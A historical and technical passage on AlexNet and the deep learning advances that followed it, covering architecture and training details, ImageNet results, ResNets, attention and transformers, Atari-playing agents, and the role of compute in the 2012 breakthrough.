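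The last three layers are fully connected, so every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The first two have 4,096 units each, and the last has 1,000, each of which produces a score for one category. The program turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j), where z_i is the score for category i and the sum runs over all categories. If the scores were 8 for leopard, 6 for jaguar and 5 for snow leopard, and all the others were too low to matter, the probabilities would be 84%, 11% and 4%. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label.

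In the contest, the program did this for ten patches of each photograph (the four corners, the centre, and the mirror image of each) and averaged the probabilities. On the 2010 test images, whose labels the organisers had released, averaging reduced the top-5 error from 18.3% to 17.0%.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the layer sizes, so we can calculate how the network's 60 million parameters are divided among the layers. The first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 × 96 = 34,848 weights. The first fully connected layer has 6 × 6 × 256 × 4,096 = 37,748,736, more than half of the total. These counts leave out the biases, which add very little.

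| Layer | Output | Weights | Multiplications per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 | 105 million |
| Convolutional 2 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 | 224 million |
| Convolutional 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 | 150 million |
| Convolutional 4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 | 112 million |
| Convolutional 5 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 | 75 million |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 37,748,736 | 38 million |
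| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 17 million |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 4 million |

The convolutional layers have less than 4% of the weights but account for more than 90% of the multiplications, because the program reuses each filter at every position. They also matter more to accuracy than their share of the weights suggests. When Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton removed any one of the middle layers, the top-1 error, which counts only the network's best guess, rose by about 2 percentage points.

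### Training on two gaming cards

The team trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, each with 512 processors. They programmed the cards in CUDA, which had not yet been a success for Nvidia. CUDA downloads had peaked in 2009 and were in the middle of a three-year decline.

One card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network they wanted, so they put half of the filters on each of two cards and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. The third convolutional layer takes input from both cards, while the fourth and fifth take input only from their own. The two-card network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-card network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. This difference reflects the benefit of a larger network, and probably understates it, because the one-card network kept its fully connected layers at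 full size and so had more than half as many parameters as the two-card network.

The team considered its most important change to be replacing the sigmoid in each unit with f(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive inputs alone and turns negative ones into zero. They called this a rectified linear unit. The function's slope is 1 for any positive input, whereas the sigmoid's is at most 0.25, so it doesn't weaken the error signal passing back through active units. In a test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with these units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The test measured only speed, but speed limited what the team could try. At a sixth of the speed, a training run of five or six days would take a month or more.

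Two smaller changes affected how the layers pass on their results. Response normalisation divides each unit's output by an amount that grows with the outputs of neighbouring filters at the same position: b_i = a_i / (2 + 0.0001 Σ a_j²)^0.75, where a_i is the output of filter i and the sum covers five adjacent filters. A strong response from one filter weakens the outputs of its neighbours. Normalisation reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 points. The second change was overlapping pooling. Earlier networks usually placed their pooling windows side by side, while AlexNet's windows are three values wide and start two values apart, so they overlap. This reduced the error by another 0.3 points.

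The remaining techniques mainly served to prevent overfitting. This was a serious risk because the network had 60 million parameters to set, while the training labels supplied only about 13 million bits of information. Each label picked one of 1,000 categories, which takes about 10 bits.

The team's main defence against overfitting was to alter the images. In each pass through the data, the program took a random 224 × 224 patch from each 256 × 256 image and sometimes mirrored it, which gives about 2,000 versions of every picture. These versions are very similar, so they help much less than 2,000 new photographs would. Producing them did not slow training, because the computer's ordinary processor prepared them while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch. Without them, the network overfitted so badly that the team would have had to make it much smaller. The program also shifted the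 colours of each image slightly to imitate changes in lighting, which reduced the top-1 error by more than one percentage point.

Dropout was a new method from Hinton's group. For each training image, the program sets the output of every unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half. A unit therefore cannot depend on any particular other unit being active, and has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of units. After training, the program uses all the units and halves their outputs, which is roughly like averaging the predictions of a huge number of smaller networks. Dropout doubled the number of training steps the network needed. The team reported substantial overfitting without it, but gave no figure.

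They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The full rule is v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − ε ∂E/∂w, followed by w ← w + v, where w is a weight, v is the change made to it, ε is the step size and E is the error on a batch of 128 images. The term 0.9v, called momentum, keeps the weight moving in the direction of recent steps, and −0.0005εw is the decay. Researchers normally use weight decay to limit overfitting and accept a somewhat higher training error. In AlexNet it reduced the training error as well, and the team said the network needed it to learn, again without giving a figure.

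Krizhevsky and his colleagues started training from small random weights. They expected pretraining to help but left it out to keep their experiments simple. They manually cut the step size to a tenth of its value whenever the validation error stopped falling, which happened three times. The network went through the training images about 90 times in five to six days, or roughly 240 images a second.

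Understanding AI writes that the graphics cards made training hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. IDSIA had measured much smaller speed-ups, of 40 to 50 times, for its own networks. But even if each card was only 50 times faster, a single ordinary processor would have needed about a year and a half to train AlexNet.

### The result, and why two figures are in use

The team entered the contest as SuperVision. In the official results (ImageNet, 2012), its best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, ISI, a University of Tokyo group. On the 100,000 test images, SuperVision got about 15,300 wrong and ISI about 26,200.

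Many accounts instead give 16.4%, the error of another SuperVision entry. That entry averaged the predictions of five networks like the one described above, all trained only on the images the organisers supplied. For the 15.3% entry, the team added two networks that they had first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories, and then adjusted to the contest's 1,000 categories. The contest allowed this, but 16.4% is the fairer figure for comparing methods, and the organisers used it when they presented the results. A single network trained on the supplied images had an error of 18.2%, still 8 points lower than that of ISI's entry, which combined several classifiers.

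The separately measured improvements explain only a small part of the difference. The larger two-card network, response normalisation and overlapping pooling together reduced top-5 error by 2.7 points, if their effects add up. The faster units, the altered images and dropout probably mattered more, because they made it possible to train such a large network. But the paper gives no top-5 figures for the network without them, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

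The network probably did not win through luck or through tuning to one particular test. Its entry, SuperVision, did better than the runner-up on nearly all of the contest's categories. It also won the second task, which required drawing a box around the object as well as naming it, with an error of 33.5% against 50.0% for a group from Oxford. Oxford's program did as well only on the 239 categories whose objects were hardest to locate. On a much larger set, with 10,184 categories, AlexNet's top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result.

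Most of the contestants did badly on some categories. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012) reports that the average error rate across all the entries was 0.2% for geysers but 88% for ladles. Hatchets and spatulas were almost as hard to recognize as ladles.

Krizhevsky presented the network at a workshop in Florence on 12 October 2012. Li had a baby at home in California and had meant to skip the workshop, but flew over when she saw the scores. She wrote that most people in her field had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". LeCun stood up after the talk and called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Jitendra Malik was also in the room. He had told Hinton that only results on real-world images would convince people like him.

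### How large a break it was

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses the contest's winning scores to estimate how long the field would have taken to match AlexNet at its earlier pace. It concludes that AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the trend. That is below the ten-year threshold for a large jump in AI Impacts' wider project, which looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology.

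The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points, to 16.4%, between 2011 and 2012. At 2.4 points a year, the second fall would have taken almost four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years early. But error rates probably do not fall in a straight line, since going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which makes AlexNet four years early, and with one divided by the error rate, which makes it six years early.

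The earlier trend consists of only two winning scores. Any two points lie on a straight line, so they don't show how much the winning score normally varies from year to year. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the earlier curve is "entirely ambiguous", but the speed of earlier progress is just as uncertain. If Xerox had scored 27.0% in 2011 instead of 25.8%, the same three calculations would give about 8, 10 and 14 years. If Xerox had not entered, the University of Amsterdam would have won with 31.0%, which is worse than the winning score of 2010, and there would be no progress to extrapolate. Someone who wanted AlexNet to look ordinary could instead extrapolate from Xerox's own entries, which improved by 7.8 points in a year, and conclude that AlexNet was less than a year early.

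The test also changed between contests. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, and in 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. Xerox entered again in 2012 with the French institute INRIA. They reported that better training had improved their results on the validation images by about 2%, yet their contest error was 27.1%, up from Xerox's 25.8% in 2011. The 2012 images were therefore probably harder, and AlexNet's lead over the 2011 winner would probably have been larger than 9.4 points if both had been tested on the same images.

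We can't tell from the contest's history before 2012 whether AlexNet was two years early or fifteen. Comparing the 2012 entries with each other is much more reliable, because all the teams worked on the same images. The best entries from Tokyo, Oxford, Xerox with INRIA, and Amsterdam had error rates between 26.2% and 29.6%. The four teams used refined versions of the same hand-designed pipeline and had made little or no visible progress since 2011. AlexNet's error rate was almost 10 percentage points lower than the best of theirs.

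Later results suggest that 2012 was more the start of a faster trend than a single jump. The winning error rate fell from 25.8% to 16.4% that year, a 36% reduction, compared with 9% the year before. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate in 2014 as 6.7%, which means it also fell by an average of 36% a year over the next two years.

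## How neural networks took over vision, language and game playing, 2013 to 2017

Jitendra Malik recalled that AlexNet's result impressed everyone at the October 2012 workshop, but that people disagreed about how general it was. Some doubted that a network that could name the main object in a photograph would help with harder tasks, such as finding every object in a scene. Some suspected that the result was fragile and that other groups would fail to reproduce it. Gradient descent stops at whichever local minimum of the error it reaches, and nobody could explain why that minimum should be a good one.

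### Object detection, and the result repeated

Malik himself helped settle the question about finding objects. The standard test was PASCAL VOC, in which a program must draw a box around every object from 20 categories, such as chairs, buses and cows. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. For each category, the program ranks its boxes by confidence, and average precision measures what share of them are correct as one goes down the list and finds more of the real objects. The final score is the mean of the average precisions for all categories. Scores had barely improved between 2010 and 2012.

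Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, combined AlexNet with an older method for finding regions of an image that might contain objects. Their program, R-CNN, first uses that method to pick out about 2,000 regions. It stretches or squeezes each region to the fixed size that AlexNet needs, runs it through the network and takes the 4,096 numbers from the last hidden layer. A support vector machine for each category uses these numbers to score the region, and the program drops any region that overlaps a higher-scoring one of the same category.

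On the 2010 version of the test, R-CNN scored 53.7%. A system from Amsterdam that used the same candidate regions, but described them with visual words, scored 35.1%. The best earlier system on the leaderboard scored 40.4%. A last step that adjusts the edges of the boxes added 3.5 points to R-CNN's score, but it would have won easily without that step.

PASCAL had only a few thousand training images, far too few for a network with 60 million parameters. Girshick's group therefore trained the network on the ImageNet contest images first, then replaced its last layer and continued training on PASCAL with a smaller step size. On the 2007 version of the test, this second stage raised the score by 8 points, to 54.2%. Even the network trained only on ImageNet scored 46.2%, compared with 33.7% for a leading system with hand-designed features. The features it had learned for classifying images were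 also good for locating objects, so a laboratory with little data of its own could reuse them.

R-CNN also helped to reduce doubt about whether AlexNet could be reproduced. The Berkeley group had retrained the network with its own software and a simpler procedure, and got a top-1 error only 2.2 points higher than the original's. The 2013 ImageNet contest, which attracted more teams (24) than the previous three contests combined, was stronger evidence. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks. Nine teams beat AlexNet's top-5 error of 16.4%. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% in one year, and Amsterdam's fell from 29.6% to 14.3%.

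Nobody could answer the doubt about gradient descent. Malik was content to leave the explanation to theorists, since training worked for so many different people. But researchers who tried to build deeper networks soon found a case in which gradient descent clearly failed.

### Training networks with more than a hundred layers

AlexNet had eight layers of weights, and Oxford's entry in the 2014 contest had up to 19. Adding layers made training slow and delicate, because a small change in the lower layers alters the inputs of every layer above them.

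In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Ioffe and Szegedy rescaled the input to each unit's curve during training. For each batch of examples, the program computes the mean μ and variance σ² of a unit's input and replaces each value x with x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the values in a batch of four are 2, 4, 6 and 8, they become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The unit then receives γx̂ + β, where γ and β are parameters set by training, so the network can undo the rescaling if that lowers the error. Values near zero keep a sigmoid unit off the flat ends of its curve. With this change and the larger parameter updates it allowed, a leading ImageNet network reached its old accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

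Batch normalisation made it possible to train networks with dozens of layers, but adding layers did not always make a network more accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet and found that the deeper one made more mistakes, which they called the degradation problem. Overfitting could not be the reason, because the 34-layer network also had a higher error on the training images.

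It is strange that the 34-layer network had a higher error, because a 34-layer network can do anything an 18-layer network can. Copying the 18 trained layers and setting the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged would give the same error as the 18-layer network. So a solution at least that good existed, but gradient descent did not find it. Kaiming He's group checked that the error signals were not vanishing, and training for three times as long did not help.

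To fix this, they added the input of each small group of layers to its output. A group of two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ then computes y = x + F(x), where F(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x). If the group does best by passing x on unchanged, training only has to push the weights towards zero. In an ordinary network, the two layers would have to learn weights that reproduce x exactly, which He and colleagues suspected was much harder for gradient descent. The addition needs no extra parameters and almost no computation, so they could compare networks that were otherwise identical. The table gives top-1 error on the ImageNet validation images.

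| Layers | Ordinary network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| 50 | not reported | 22.9% |
| 101 | not reported | 21.8% |
| 152 | not reported | 21.4% |

At 18 layers the connections made training faster but did not change the final error. At 34 layers the network had a lower error than the 18-layer one if it had the connections, and a higher error if it didn't. The 152-layer network needed less computation per image than Oxford's 19-layer network because its layers were much narrower.

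On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while a residual network of the same depth had an error of 6.4%. Kaiming He's group then trained a residual network with 1,202 layers. Its error was below 0.1% on the training images but 7.9% on the test images, worse than the 110-layer residual network's. The group blamed overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images. Yet with almost 400 parameters per training image, it still classified 92% of new images correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the usual expectation that such a network would overfit badly.

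### The contest to 2017, and what "human level" meant

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, when He's residual networks won. The winning error was about 3% in 2016, according to Li and Deng, and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*. The organisers then ended the classification contest.

In February 2015, between two contests, He's group reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* (2015). Ioffe and Szegedy reported 4.8% the same month. The human error rate of 5.1% came from one person.

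Russakovsky and colleagues had measured human error for their 2014 review of the contest. Their first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, choosing up to five of the 1,000 categories for each. A web page written by Andrej Karpathy showed 13 example pictures for every category. The test took about 25 hours, at roughly one image a minute. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list. Five people without training who tried the task informally for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020) did worse still, with a median error of 19%.

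A score on 1,500 images is also imprecise. Chance could easily move the first annotator's result between 4% and 6%, so the difference between 5.1% and 4.94% is not meaningful. The annotator also made different kinds of mistake from GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. More than a third of the annotator's errors were on fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors were on small or thin objects, which caused none of the annotator's errors. He's group wrote that its result did not show that machines see better than people in general. Jian Sun, a member of the group, told Eckel (2015), in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, that computers were better at telling breeds of sheep apart but still sometimes confused a sheep with a cow.

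*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) made a much better comparison between people and networks. Top-5 error understates how often a program fails at fine distinctions. For example, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle but not its kind can guess all five. The study allowed one guess per image and accepted any label that applied. Five of the researchers trained for the task and then labelled 2,000 images. Their accuracy on the original ImageNet images ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%, 3 to 9 points better than the networks of early 2015. The best network of 2020 reached 95.5%. Three of the five had seen the test images while preparing the labels, at least six months earlier, but the top scorer was not one of them.

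Networks overtook untrained people at about the time of AlexNet. Within three years they were close enough to well-trained people that the comparison depended on the scoring method, though they probably did not overtake them in 2015.

### Were the gains an artefact of the test sets?

By 2017 researchers had been tuning networks against the same few test sets for years. If a thousand teams each try many designs and publish the ones that score well, some of those designs will have scored well only because they happen to suit the test images. A sceptic could argue that much of the progress since 2012 came from the field as a whole overfitting to those test sets.

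Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by building a new test set. CIFAR-10 came from a larger collection of tiny images sorted by keyword. They picked about 2,000 unused images from that collection under the same keywords, following the original labelling rules. They then ran 30 published models on the new images.

Every model did worse on the new images than on the old ones. Widely used networks fell from about 93% to 85%, a drop equal to several years of apparent progress, and the best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, with few models moving more than three places. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of about 1.6 points on the new ones. The newest models lost the least accuracy even though they had the most tuning behind them, which suggests that the gains had not come from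 tuning to the old test set.

Learned features even increased their lead over fixed ones on the new images. The accuracy of a classifier that used fixed random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, so the best network's lead over it widened from 11.5 points to 19.9. But the best network's error rate grew by a larger factor, rising to 2.4 times its previous level, while the error rate of the classifier with random features less than doubled.

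The new images may have been slightly harder in a way nobody noticed. Shankar's group tested this for ImageNet, where a similar replication had lowered the best models' top-1 accuracy by 11%. The five people they tested did equally well on the old and new images, to within a point, while every network lost 5 to 8 points even with the fairer scoring. The progress on these benchmarks was therefore real, but networks were more sensitive than people to small changes in how the pictures were collected.

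### From word vectors to translation

A network needs numbers as input, and the simplest way to turn words into numbers is to give each word in the vocabulary its own unit. That makes "cat" as different from "kitten" as from "parliament". In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, a fast way of learning a vector, or list of a few hundred numbers, for each word. The program processes billions of words of text and adjusts the vectors so that each word's vector helps to predict the words around it. Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. Some differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The usual demonstration excludes the three input words from the possible answers, which makes the result look neater than it is.

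Translating a sentence takes more than a vector for each word, because the order and number of words change between languages. The systems that Google and others used at the time extracted translations of short phrases from millions of translated sentences, then searched for the most plausible way to combine them.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three builders of AlexNet, moved to Google and in 2014 published a different approach with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. One recurrent network, the encoder, reads the source sentence word by word and ends with 8,000 numbers that represent all of it. A second, the decoder, starts from those numbers and produces the translation one word at a time, taking each word it produces as its next input. Both used Long Short-Term Memory, the 1990s remedy for vanishing gradients. Translations were scored on BLEU,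 a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. From English to French, five encoder-decoder pairs together scored 34.8, slightly more than the 33.3 of a phrase-based system, even though they had no phrase table and no rules of grammar.

The weakness of this design was that it had to fit a sentence of 50 words into the same 8,000 numbers as a sentence of five. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this limit in the same year with a mechanism called attention. Their encoder keeps a vector h_j for every word of the source sentence. Before producing each new word, the decoder gives every source word a relevance score, turns the scores into weights α_j with the softmax formula that AlexNet used for its categories, and takes the weighted average Σ α_j h_j as its input. A small network computes the scores, and backpropagation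 trains it with the rest of the system, so nobody has to mark which French word corresponds to which English one. In their experiments, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and accuracy no longer fell sharply on long sentences.

Google began to replace its phrase-based translator in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. The new system had eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, with attention between them. The engineers had found that plain stacks of recurrent layers worked badly beyond about six, and they used residual connections to go deeper. People who knew both languages rated translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6:

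| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

Google summarised the gain as a 60% average reduction in errors. More exactly, the new system closed between 58% and 87% of the gap between the old system and human translators. The raters judged isolated, fairly simple sentences, so the test missed mistakes that only show up across a paragraph, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. Google ran the test itself, but had little reason to make its existing product look bad.

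Recurrent networks remained slow to train because they have to finish one word before starting on the next. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, dropped recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their network, the transformer, uses attention to give each word information from the other words in its sentence. It multiplies the word's vector by three learned tables of numbers to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The relevance of word j to word i is q_i · k_j/√d, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and d is the number of entries in each. The same softmax formula turns these scores into weights, and word i receives the weighted average of the values.

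In "the bank of the river", suppose that when the program updates the vector for "bank", "river" scores 3, "bank" itself scores 1 and the other words score too low to matter. The new vector is then 88% the value of "river" and 12% the value of "bank", so later layers can treat the word as a riverbank. Attention by itself ignores word order, so at the start the program adds a code for each word's position to that word's vector.

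During training, a transformer can process all the words of a sentence at once, which suits graphics cards. It scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, when translating English to French, while a single copy of Google's recurrent system scored 39.9. The transformer used about a sixth of the training compute. In 2017 it was mainly a better translator. Its importance became clear later, when researchers trained much larger versions on ordinary text and found that the error fell predictably with size, following formulas called scaling laws.

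### Learning to play Atari games

Programs for recognition and translation learn from right answers supplied by people, but a program learning to play a video game gets only a score, often long after the move that earned it. DeepMind, a London company that later built the Go program AlphaGo, applied a convolutional network to this problem in 2013, on seven Atari games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, a 2015 paper by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, extended the work to 49 games.

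The network takes the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number for each possible action. That number, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, counting later rewards slightly less. After each move, the program compares its estimate with r + 0.99 max Q(s′, a′), the reward r it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′. Suppose the estimate was 5, the move gained a point, and the best next action has an estimated value of 4.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455, so gradient descent raises the estimate a little. In this way, credit for a point passes back, move by move, to the actions that led to it.

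Earlier attempts to combine this rule with neural networks were often unstable. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the network keeps training on the same situation, and every change to its weights also changes the targets it is trained to match. DeepMind stored the most recent million frames of play and trained the network on random samples from them. It also computed the targets with an older copy of the network, which it updated only every 10,000 steps. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the agent averaged 317 points with both measures and 3 with neither.

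DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, with the same design and settings. The agent did better than the best earlier learning programs on 43 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. The comparison with people is rough because the tester had about two hours of practice on each game, while the agent had the equivalent of 38 days.

The agent did best in games where quick reactions earn points at once, and scored 13 times as much as the tester in Breakout. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and avoid a skull before reaching the first key. The agent explored by pressing buttons at random, which almost never produces that whole sequence, and it scored zero.

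## Why it happened in 2012 and not earlier

Most of the methods behind AlexNet were old by 2012. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, and LeCun had used it to train a convolutional network by 1989. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990-1991*, writes that his laboratory in Munich published many of the ideas behind the later boom within 12 months in 1990 and 1991. He is claiming credit for his own group, but networks much like AlexNet did exist two decades earlier. Researchers may still have lacked a few ideas, enough labelled data, or enough compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model).

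### Hinton's list

In the course slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues attribute backpropagation's failure in the 1990s to computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and networks that were too small and started from badly chosen weights. They call these the real reasons, in contrast to the popular explanation that backpropagation could not make good use of several hidden layers, while support vector machines worked better and needed less expertise. A version of Hinton's list in slides from the University of Waterloo adds the wrong type of nonlinearity, the curve that each unit applies to its input, and puts the datasets at thousands of times too small and the computers at millions of times too slow.

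The size of the starting weights matters because it determines whether a signal shrinks or grows as it passes through the layers. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The typical squared size of the sum is then 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 times that of an input. If each unit passes on its sum unchanged, the signal's squared size falls to a tenth at every layer and to a hundred-thousandth after five. A standard deviation of 0.1 would make it grow tenfold per layer, and 1/√1000, or about 0.03, would keep it steady. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* argues that bad starting weights limit a network's final performance even when the data are perfect.

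The choice of starting weights probably doesn't explain a 20-year delay. LeCun's 1989 network already scaled them to the number of inputs, whereas AlexNet used a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer. AlexNet did set the biases in most of its hidden layers to 1, so that the rectified units began with positive inputs and could start learning. These units made training six times faster, which was useful but small compared with other improvements by factors of thousands.

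*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, was reprinted in 2017 with a new prologue and epilogue. The prologue attributes the earlier failures to a lack of both labelled data and computation, and the epilogue calls ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Yet the original text had said that memory and training time were the main limits on the network's size, which points to compute. A speaker in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, who had heard Hinton talk about neural nets at Berkeley in about 1981, also thought computing power had made the biggest difference, ahead of ImageNet and the changes to the algorithm.

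These are the opinions of people who took part, and Hinton had been wrong before about what was missing. In the abstract of an undated talk, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, he reasoned that a vision system would probably need about as many parameters as the human visual system has synapses, roughly a trillion. He concluded that it would have to learn its features from unlabelled images, but AlexNet learned all of its features from labelled ones.

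### AlexNet on the computers of the 1990s

Understanding AI compares AlexNet with a network LeCun described in 1998. LeCun's network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many. AlexNet's training set had 20 times as many images as the MNIST digit set, and each image had about 150 times as many input numbers.

Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations, an estimate based on the sizes of its layers. One forward pass on an image needs about 725 million multiplications, each with an addition, or 1.45 billion operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which brings the total to 4.35 billion per image. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so it processed 108 million images in all. Two graphics cards did this in five to six days, together performing about a trillion operations a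 second.

LeCun's 1989 digit reader shows how fast an older computer ran in practice. The network needed about 64,000 multiplications per image, and a Sun workstation took three days to show it 167,693 images. By the same counting, the workstation performed about 250,000 operations a second.

| Computer | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989 | 250,000 | 60,000 years |
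| Good desktop computer, 1999 | 500 million (assumed) | 30 years |
| ASCI Red supercomputer, 1997 | 1 trillion (benchmark speed) | 5 days at best |
| Two graphics cards, 2012 | 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days |

The cards were 4 million times faster than the workstation and about 2,000 times faster than the desktop. Both of Hinton's speed figures are therefore reasonable, depending on whether the comparison starts in the late 1980s or the late 1990s.

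ASCI Red, which the United States government used to simulate nuclear weapons, is the surprising entry. Its figure comes from a benchmark that suits such machines well, and training a network would have run more slowly because thousands of processors would have had to exchange results after every small batch of images. But even at a tenth of the benchmark speed, ASCI Red could in principle have trained AlexNet in about two months, 15 years before AlexNet existed.

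### Rebuilding the 1989 digit reader

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy ran a nearly controlled test of how much modern ideas help without more compute. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, which had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. The original images seem to be lost, so he used the same number of MNIST digits, shrunk to the same size. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, down from three days in 1989. His version got 4.09% of 2,007 test digits wrong, compared with 5.00% in the original paper.

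He then updated the training method one step at a time, keeping the network the same size. The first four changes in the table are cumulative.

| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 4.09% |
| Softmax outputs and the matching error measure | 4.38% |
| A newer form of gradient descent, with some weight decay | 3.59% |
| Images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified units | 1.59% |
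| 1989 methods with 50,000 training images | 2.74% |
| All the modern methods with 50,000 training images | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and seven times as much data alone removed about a third. Adding the extra data to the modern methods reduced the errors only from 32 to 24, which could be chance on a test this small. Karpathy also watched the test error as he chose his changes, which makes the results look slightly better than they should.

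The largest single gain came from shifting the images, an easy way to make more data. A plain network from 2010 benefited in the same way. According to cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*, the IDSIA network that got 0.35% of MNIST digits wrong with distorted training images would have got about 1.6% wrong without them. That is no better than the networks with one or two hidden layers that Bengio and LeCun had listed in 2007. Distorting the images required no new labels, but the network had to train on them for about 800 passes, which was practical only on a graphics card.

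After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a transformer of about the same size as the convolutional network, and it did worse. He noted that residual connections and batch normalisation mostly help much larger networks. He concluded that someone sent back to 1989 would eventually need a bigger computer to make further progress.

Modern methods would have raised the training time of LeCun's 1989 network from three days to almost 12, which would still have been practical for him. So the field was missing ideas that would have improved results immediately. But this test used small, centred digits, which networks could already recognise. The small network would have failed on photographs, since it had fewer parameters than AlexNet's first layer alone.

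### Measuring compute and algorithms separately

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 it doubled about every six months. The earlier doubling time is estimated from only 19 systems over 58 years, with a plausible range of 17 to 29 months, but even 17 months is long enough to leave no doubt that growth sped up.

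The earlier trend ended near 2 × 10^14 operations, and AlexNet used over 2,000 times as much. At one doubling every 21 months, a typical notable system would not have matched AlexNet's compute until about 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, lists a University of Montréal research network from May 2010 at 3.5 × 10^14 operations. AlexNet used about 1,300 times as much little more than two years later. The increase was this large because researchers moved to graphics cards and were willing to run them for days, as chips did not improve that much in two years.

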